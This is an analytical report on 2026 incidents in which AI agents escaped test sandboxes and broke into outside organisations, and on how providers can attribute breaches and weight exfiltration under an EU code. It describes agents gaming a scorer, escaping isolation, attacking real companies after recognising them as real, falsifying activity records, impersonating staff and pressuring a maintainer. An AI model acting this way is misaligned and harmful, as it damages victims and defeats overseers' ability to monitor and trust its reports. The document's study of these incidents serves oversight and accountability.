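A sandbox escape is closer to weight exfiltration when the model runs on the same machine as its tools, as Qwen did in Air and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that gains full control of that machine can read the weights. An escape could also be a first step towards exfiltration if the sandbox is inside the provider's network and the agent can reach the stored weights from there.

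An agent might also copy only its surrounding software to another computer and keep using the provider's model through an ordinary account. The weights would not have moved, and the provider could stop the agent by closing the account, but the other computer's owner might think the model had copied itself.

Weights can also be taken without any agent escaping, since a copied file does nothing until something runs it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that even if a model exfiltrates its own weights, the agent might not have escaped. An agent may include its memory, its current context or a group of subagents as well as its weights. Its goals may also concern only itself, in which case a copy would be a separate agent whose success didn't matter to the original.

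This is a reasonable point about what an agent is, but the Code's definition is about the weights. The point may also matter less in practice when the rest of the agent is copied too. In Air and colleagues' chain, each copy received the agent's software and original prompt along with the weights, and continued the same task.

### None known is not none occurred

No self-exfiltration is publicly known, but this is only limited evidence that none has happened, because providers have been slow to notice other things their models did. The earliest known breach by Anthropic's models took place in April 2026. Gallagher and colleagues report that the company discovered it in late July, when it audited its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. The tests comprised 141,006 evaluation runs. According to BTPM, the companies that the models had hacked did not know about it either.

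In a larger search that followed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). It is unclear how many, if any, involved model weights.

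The lack of known cases is better evidence of absence for weight exfiltration than for sandbox escapes. An escaped agent can do damage with a few short commands. Exfiltrating and running a very large model means moving terabytes of data and using dozens of specialised chips, which leaves more traces for a provider or the chips' owner to find.

Those traces can be hard to recognise. Air and colleagues point out that their agents transferred the files in several ways, and that AI companies routinely move large models between machines. They also cite a 2024 figure of 10 days for the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion, while their agents made a copy in less than an hour. A human thief could hide the theft for even longer by storing the weights without running them.

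A provider might also report an exfiltration confidentially to the AI Office, so the regulator could know of a case that the public does not.

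## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems?

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. Most were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that apply to customers' versions.

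One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The other carried out most of the breach. OpenAI at first described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol and awaiting release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its August technical report, OpenAI instead called it an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

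The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them to break into the company's systems.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the best account of how many agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that agents had improvised inside the software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 joined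 the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve by exploiting the intended weakness, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. Submitting these would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that it did. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

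Early accounts gave a simpler motive, that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later toned down its own wording on this point. The scorer explanation is better supported because it comes from the agents' messages and reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see in full.

### What the agents reached

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. According to OpenAI, the agents also ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's cloud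 accounts, private network and messaging platform as well.

The damage could have spread much further, because many developers download models and software from Hugging Face. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change, but the change never reached released software. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

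The agents took over a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and launched part of the attack from there. They also stored files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

### When the breach began

Published accounts give several start dates, mostly because they count from different events:

- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after an interruption, and the first of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started that evening.
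- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet. OpenAI treats this as the start of the incident.
- **9 July:** Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins. It covers about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs on a code sandbox, according to an extract in skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.
- **11 July:** Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems.

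These dates are compatible. The first extraction was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and Hugging Face's reconstruction ends almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That fits the company's statement that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The most sensible start date for the breach, as opposed to the escape, is therefore 11 July.

In May, during unrelated training runs, OpenAI's agents found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts and used them to look for files and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach.

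### Who noticed

OpenAI had at least two chances to stop the agents beforehand. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the software service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and restricted its use, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

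Hugging Face noticed the breach first, with the help of AI tools that search its security records for unusual patterns. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems led to a new investigation. On 20 July investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the breach and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told the public the next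 day.

OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. It might have taken longer to find out if other agents had not attacked its own systems. In separate test runs on 19 July, those agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. But this kind of access is closer to what a model would need to reach its own weights than anything the agents did at Hugging Face.

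The independent investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not question the research model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The broad numbers are fairly reliable because the records cover most of the agents' messages and actions, but the descriptions of what particular agents were trying to do are less reliable.

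### Anthropic's three incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began an audit of 141,006 test runs. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The audit found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, or about one in every 23,500. This rate is low, but developers run these tests often enough for rare behaviour to matter.

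As in ExploitGym, Claude had to retrieve a hidden flag, this time from a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside security company that supplied the test environment, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber filters, but the models still had their safety training.

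In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real organisation instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

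In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, intending the fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages, and Claude used the credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems.

Mythos 5 had noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. It also worked hard to open a PyPI account, including trying and failing to raise money for a phone number. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

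The third incident involved an unreleased research model. After failing to reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that this target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

In all three break-ins, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incident dated back to April, but Anthropic found all three on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July.

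### Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Irregular also oversaw tests that led to hacking incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI says its incidents at Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. In Meta's incident, one of its models hacked another company during a security test, and Meta was investigating by early August (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test*).

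Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said his company had not set up the isolation as intended, and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Lahav has a reason to protect the developers who are his customers, but he was also admitting his own company's mistake. If he is right, these incidents are weaker evidence about the four developers' models than the same number of independent incidents would be, because one evaluator's errors exposed the models to the internet in all of them.

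The UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents had taken unauthorised actions online. Misconfiguration can't explain what happened, because the Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive people, it used invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to the Institute's account in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

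### Cases since October 2026

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. To see how the agents would react to an impossible task, a research company called Trajectory Labs had told them to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the agents looked for administrators' credentials and posed as Epoch staff, although nobody had told them to do either.

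Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages and recorded more than 200 attempts to reach the test's private records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

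Five days later, an AI security tool called ARTEX got into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, while a security researcher was testing the tool in what was supposed to be a closed environment. It downloaded customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a system, but by then the download was complete. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the researcher came forward and said that the breach was an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm confirmed that his tool was responsible. The public still doesn't know how the tool got out of the test environment.

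In November Google reported a deliberate automated attack. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) says that Russian-speaking hackers set up agents to find and exploit software weaknesses without human help, and used them against French websites. Google called it probably the first fully automated cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach was also autonomous, so Google's claim makes sense only if it is limited to attacks that people intended.

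The table compares six of the unintended cases.

| Case | Model and status | What people had asked for | Harm | Who discovered it | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unreleased OpenAI research model; GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Attack on a practice target | Credentials, private data and four code repositories taken | Hugging Face | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic, shared company name | Claude Opus 4.7, public | Attack on a practice target | Credentials taken, database accessed | Anthropic | Up to four months |
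| Anthropic, malicious package | Claude Mythos 5, selected partners | Attack on a practice target | Package ran on 15 systems, credentials taken | Anthropic | Up to four months |
| Anthropic, wide scan | Research model, unreleased | Attack on a practice target | One company's application breached | Anthropic | Up to four months |
| Epoch AI | Gemini 4 Argon, according to Trajectory Labs | Answers to problems that did not exist | Attempts to reach private records | Epoch AI | Up to 27 days |
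| WorkOS | ARTEX, a security tool under test | Test in a closed environment | Customer data taken | WorkOS | About five weeks at most |

The Hugging Face, Epoch AI and WorkOS cases all involved heavy activity, and the organisations under attack noticed them within days. The Anthropic incidents were much smaller and might never have been discovered if OpenAI's announcement had not prompted a search.

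### Operational failure or misalignment?

In its July account, Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to operational failure (a mistake by the people who set up or supervise a system) than to misalignment (a model's aims or methods differing from what its developers intended). The models had instructions to attack and had been falsely told that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

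Anthropic's evidence also supports the opposite reading. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was live. Mythos 5 identified exactly why its plan might be wrong, then dismissed the concern with a poor argument. The wrong setup explains why these models could reach real companies, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the companies were real. The newest model's better behaviour is encouraging, but it comes from one incident in a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from the comparison.

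A month later, the company moved towards the opposite interpretation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to operational security problems and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the misleading setup had contributed, and had not yet established to what extent the models had realised they were on the real internet.

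The case for misalignment is stronger in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents were told to use only one specified weakness, but they broke out of their isolated environment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined, so refusing was possible. OpenAI itself describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

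Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in this, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said their purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the falsified records could still mislead people, who would need them to find out what an agent had done.

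Some circumstances mitigate what the agents did. The impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an agent can be misaligned without malice, and one that uses someone else's servers to pass a test can do serious damage without aiming to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

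An experiment by Anthropic suggests how training could produce such behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Rewarding cheating can therefore be enough to cause such attacks in a simulation. The experiment doesn't establish that this caused the real attacks, though Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training tasks contributed to them.

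OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards on their public models would have caught or blocked the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim but think the safeguards would probably have stopped many of the actions at Hugging Face. If so, ordinary customers would find it harder to cause a similar attack.

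## What evidence shows that a model caused a breach?

Under the Code, a provider must report a breach if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it, or if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did, so proof is not required. Whether a suspicion is reasonable depends on the evidence, and the provider, the victim and outside researchers usually each hold only part of it.

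### The standard

Under the Code's wording, whether a model took part in a breach is a separate question from whether its part led to the breach. In the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, "suspect with reasonable likelihood" applies to the causal link, while the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. On a literal reading, a provider that only suspects its model took part has no deadline yet, which would reward providers for not investigating. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, because these rarely prove which model was involved.

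Courts require stronger evidence than the Code does. In England and the United States, someone who sues for damages generally has to show that their version of events is more likely than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Code attaches no percentage to "reasonable likelihood", but it treats suspecting the link between the model and the breach as an alternative to establishing it, so the standard must be lower than proof and is probably lower than 50%. A lower standard makes sense for a report that may only begin an investigation. The provider can leave gaps in the report as long as it records them. A mistaken report wastes some working hours, which is less serious than the imprisonment that can follow a mistaken verdict.

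The Code doesn't define "led to" either. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works poorly when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. Suppose two agents, built on different companies' models, independently find the same exposed password and both use it to copy the same files. Each company could truthfully say that the files would have been copied without its model. In some such cases, courts ask instead whether the conduct made a material contribution to the harm, meaning one that was more than trivial.

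The phrase "directly or indirectly" fits a material contribution test better than a but-for test, as the Hugging Face breach shows. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion primarily to the internal research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If the breach would have happened without GPT-5.6 Sol, that model would not count as a cause under a but-for test, even though it took part.

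In September 2025, the Commission explained what it means by an indirect cause, but in draft guidance for a different group of companies, the providers of high-risk AI systems, who report incidents under Article 73. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission considers an indirect link sufficient. A provider must therefore report an incident if its AI system gives an incorrect medical analysis and the patient is harmed through a doctor's later decision. The same applies when a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. Another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), adds the condition that someone must have used the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way.

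The draft expressly excludes the duty that Article 55 places on providers of general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both duties may use it as a reference point. The firm expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, with changes before then because the draft still had many placeholders.

A hacker who follows a model's advice is analogous to the doctor, so the hacker's own decision doesn't break the causal chain. The condition about foreseeable use would rarely help a provider, because the Code requires providers to assess the risk of cyber offence in advance. The condition is harder to apply when an agent attacks a target nobody chose, but somebody was still using the agent for some purpose, and after the incidents of 2026 it would be difficult to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

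### Traces at the victim

The victim usually has the first evidence, which is the weakest on its own. Its logs may show when each command arrived, from which address, and what it tried to do. An agent may be recognizable by its speed or by how it changes its approach after each failure. Fortune reported that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, and Hugging Face noted how quickly agents can replace a failed approach with another. But ordinary attack software is also fast and often fails.

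An IP address identifies only the last computer an attack passed through. The attackers who targeted Hugging Face worked partly from an environment that a customer was renting from Modal, so the address alone would have pointed to someone uninvolved.

The style of the code and text can suggest that a language model wrote them, but it rarely shows which company's model did. It is also weak evidence of an autonomous attack, because a person can ask a chatbot for a program and then run it by hand.

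### The provider's records

A provider can have much better evidence. Transcripts contain the instructions a model received and the text it produced. Tool-call records show each command the agent's software ran and its result. Egress logs show which data left the provider's network, and account logs show which customer, employee or test was running the agent. Together, these records can link an action to a particular model version and often show whether a person had asked for it.

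These records may be missing or wrong. A provider may have deleted them or agreed with a customer not to keep them, and it has none for a stolen or openly published model that runs on someone else's machines. A transcript may also be wrong about what happened outside the model, since the model's output can describe a success that never took place. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify their records.

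The records also belong to the party with the most to lose. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task (METR, 2026). They also believed redactions to their own account had removed important information, according to Redwood Research.

The evidence is much stronger when the provider's records match the victim's. If a transcript contains an unusual command and the victim's server received exactly that command a second later, coincidence is very unlikely. Investigators have to correct for differences between the two systems' clocks, and they should look for matching details that nobody would produce by chance, such as a long random file name.

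Files allow an even more exact comparison, using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the code. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one package from the RubyGems attack by name. If a provider found that package in an agent's records and published its hash, anyone with a copy of the package could confirm the match without seeing the rest of the transcript.

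### Reruns and other suspects

A match shows that the model took part, but not what would have happened without it. To estimate that, investigators can recreate the situation in a closed environment and run it many times with and without the model. Suppose human attackers succeed in 40% of attempts with a model's help and in 10% without it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%, of the successes with the model would not have happened without it. If an agent acted on its own, investigators could compare it with an older model or a simple automated script.

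A single rerun of the model proves little because the model's output is partly random. The target may also have changed since the attack, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Even a perfect rerun shows only what the model tends to do, so it can support the other records but can't replace them.

Investigators also have to rule out other explanations. A human operator may have given the orders, which should be visible in the transcript or account log. Another company's model may have caused the breach, or an attacker may have left a false name. A model can also misidentify itself without any intention to deceive. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

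### How clues add up

An investigator can weigh a clue by estimating how many times more likely it would be if the model caused the breach than if it didn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model was responsible by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows an invented case in which a provider starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that its model caused the breach. The first clue is 20 times more likely if the model caused it, and the second is 500 times more likely.

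| Evidence so far | Odds that the model did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No clues | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| First clue | 20 to 99 | About 17% |
| Both clues, independent | 10,000 to 99 | About 99% |

A provider could plausibly report after the first clue, since a one-in-six chance that its own model caused a serious breach is reasonable grounds for suspicion. If every provider reported at that probability, though, about five in six reports would be false alarms. A provider could sensibly search its logs for a day or two first, because the results will often raise or lower the probability substantially. But a provider that waits until it is 99% sure is applying a standard close to that of a criminal court.

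The result depends on the starting probability, which is usually a guess. If it is 0.1%, the same two clues raise it to about 91%.

It also depends on the clues being independent. An impostor who puts a company's name on one file will probably put it on the next, so two signed files are hardly better evidence than one. If the second clue is only 5 times more likely once the investigator takes the first into account, the probability rises to about 50%, not 99%. If the second clue always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 17%.

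### Evidence that weights were stolen

An attacker who steals weights may leave traces only in the provider's own systems. Access logs show which people and programs read the files, and egress logs show whether a similar amount of data left the network soon afterwards. A registry of every device that is supposed to hold the weights makes an unexpected copy easier to recognise. Since the Code counts unauthorised access as exfiltration, the access logs alone may be enough to show exfiltration. But a clean log is only modest reassurance if the intruder could have altered it.

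If investigators find the files, they can compare the weights directly with the originals. An exact copy has the same hash. If somebody has trained the copy further, its hash is different, but most of its weights usually remain close to the originals, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights.

More often, the suspected copy sits behind someone else's website, and investigators can only send it questions. They then need a fingerprint, a pattern in the answers that identifies the model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a method that sends a model a few carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. With as few as eight questions, the method identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. That still allows up to one error in 20, and the experiment did not include a stolen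 model that someone had tried to disguise.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from an online service with answers from the original weights to test whether both came from the same model. With about ten answers to each question, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The method is good at finding changes, but a stolen model that the thief had trained further would also appear to be a different model.

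A provider can plant a fingerprint in a model before any theft to help identify a stolen copy. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang, Ma and colleagues trained models to give a particular strange answer to a secret question, and found that the response could survive later training. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer by chance. A thief can still block odd questions or try to find and remove the response.

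False alarms matter most when a provider searches widely. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated services, and a provider checks 1,000 services, one of which runs its stolen model. The provider will get about ten false matches along with the true one, so each match has less than a 10% chance of being right. It also isn't always possible to tell from a match whether a model was stolen or was trained on the original's answers. No fingerprint helps if the thief never lets outsiders use the copy.

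### RubyGems

RubyGems, the main public registry for the programming language Ruby, received a flood of junk packages on 11 and 12 May 2026 and stopped accepting new accounts for four days. The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026) reported that nobody yet knew who was responsible. Many of the packages copied pages from British local councils' websites into the registry, which puzzled security companies because those pages were already public. Mend.io, which helps secure RubyGems, concluded in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that somebody had planned the attack.

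Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. They examined the public packages and spoke to RubyGems. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they could not read the agents' reasoning. They found a first package from 5 May, then more than 2,000 from the two days in May, then smaller batches from late May and June.

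The first clue Kitts and colleagues had was that a language model seemed to have written the packages. They ran some of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledge that this does not link the packages to OpenAI in particular.

The second clue was the agents' choice of names. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai". These are close to a single clue repeated hundreds of times. A hoaxer could have produced them all with a short script, and a model from another company could have used the wrong name.

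The third clue was a resemblance to another incident in May, in which agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it to share answers to timed web-research tasks. According to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the RubyGems packages from June accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The researchers also said that the May packages used the same retrieval methods to access different files of a similar kind, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a web service the wiki agents had used heavily.

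In a post on his software blog, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds this clue the most convincing because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The clue is also much harder to fake than a name. The wiki incident became widely known only in September, so a hoaxer in June would have had to find an obscure website and copy its visitors' choice of files. A more plausible alternative than a hoax is that another developer's agents were working on the same set of research questions. The 49 shared files connect the wiki only with the June packages. The link to the flood in May is weaker because it is based on similar files and methods.

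In an August timeline of OpenAI's agents, Willison dated their first indirect internet access, through an internal software service, to 26 May. That was three weeks after the earliest package, which seemed to be evidence that the early packages weren't the agents'. Either the agents had found an earlier route, or the timeline was incomplete, or the early packages weren't theirs.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as "benign", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* adds that the tasks included filling in spreadsheets and writing reports, but that it was still unclear how the agents had reached the site without full internet access.

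OpenAI's confirmation is strong evidence of involvement, because the company had little to gain from a false admission. But OpenAI did not release the transcripts with it, so outsiders could not match particular packages to particular agents. RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* nevertheless credits the researchers' findings to RubyGems, which makes them look like the victim's own conclusion.

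The remaining dispute is about harm and purpose. Kitts and colleagues found that, besides reading public pages, the agents had run their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a separate site that produces documentation for Ruby packages. On 12 May the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not discover until July. According to RubyGems (2026), a key lets its holder publish new versions of every package the user owns, and works until the user deletes it. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The researchers say it could have worked under narrow conditions and can't entirely rule out that it did.

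Engadget reports that some of the agents' file names contained words such as "hack" and "evil". File names are poor evidence of purpose, and the agents' written reasoning would be much better. OpenAI's statement and the researchers' findings may both be true, because an agent can use a harmful method to complete a harmless task. The Code's causal test depends on whether the agents' involvement led to a serious breach, whatever their purpose was.

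How much of the disruption the agents caused is less certain. The Brussels Times reports that RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious files, while Mend.io counted tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts within 24 hours. According to Engadget, the agents created an account every two to three minutes, which is only 480 to 720 a day. If Mend.io's and Engadget's figures are both right, someone else may have uploaded some of the packages, and RubyGems might have had to close registrations anyway. The agents would then not be a but-for cause of the closure, but their two thousand packages would still be a material contribution.

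Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role before they published. Willison thinks OpenAI either had still not found the attack in its logs after the other incidents or knew about it and said nothing. If OpenAI had not found it, the company held the best evidence for months without knowing it, and outsiders identified the agents first from much weaker evidence.

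### GTG-1002

The public evidence in the GTG-1002 case came almost entirely from the provider, Anthropic. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated it for ten days, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

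The people directing this campaign chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. According to Anthropic, Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. Anthropic attributed the group behind the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence.

Security researchers criticised the report because it gave them very little to check. Kevin Beaumont, among others, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise (addresses, file hashes and similar details that let other organisations search their own logs for the same attacker). Anthropic also didn't name any victims or publish transcripts. Its announcement first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests in total, often several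 per second. Outsiders could tell that the first figure was implausible, but they couldn't work out the correct one.

Victims may not want publicity, and detailed transcripts could teach other attackers. These are decent reasons to withhold some of this evidence, but they don't justify withholding all technical indicators, which security companies routinely release without naming victims.

The evidence that Claude was involved is nevertheless strong. The group used accounts on Anthropic's own service, so the company could read the instructions and the resulting commands directly, and it had no obvious reason to invent the misuse of its own product. It did have a reason to make the campaign sound remarkable, because the report also promoted Claude as a tool for defenders. That casts more doubt on the estimate of 80% to 90% than on Claude's involvement, especially as Anthropic did not explain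 in detail how it measured the share. Some critics doubted that a model could do so much by itself. The results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 2026 make the claim more plausible, although they came from newer models.

The attribution to China is harder to assess. Account records can show where customers appear to connect from and what they ask for, but investigators usually have to infer a government's role from the attackers' choice of targets, working hours and links to earlier attacks. Anthropic did not publish enough of this evidence for others to repeat the analysis. The attackers' identity doesn't affect whether Claude's involvement led to the breaches, so a provider could report a case like this one without establishing who the attackers were.

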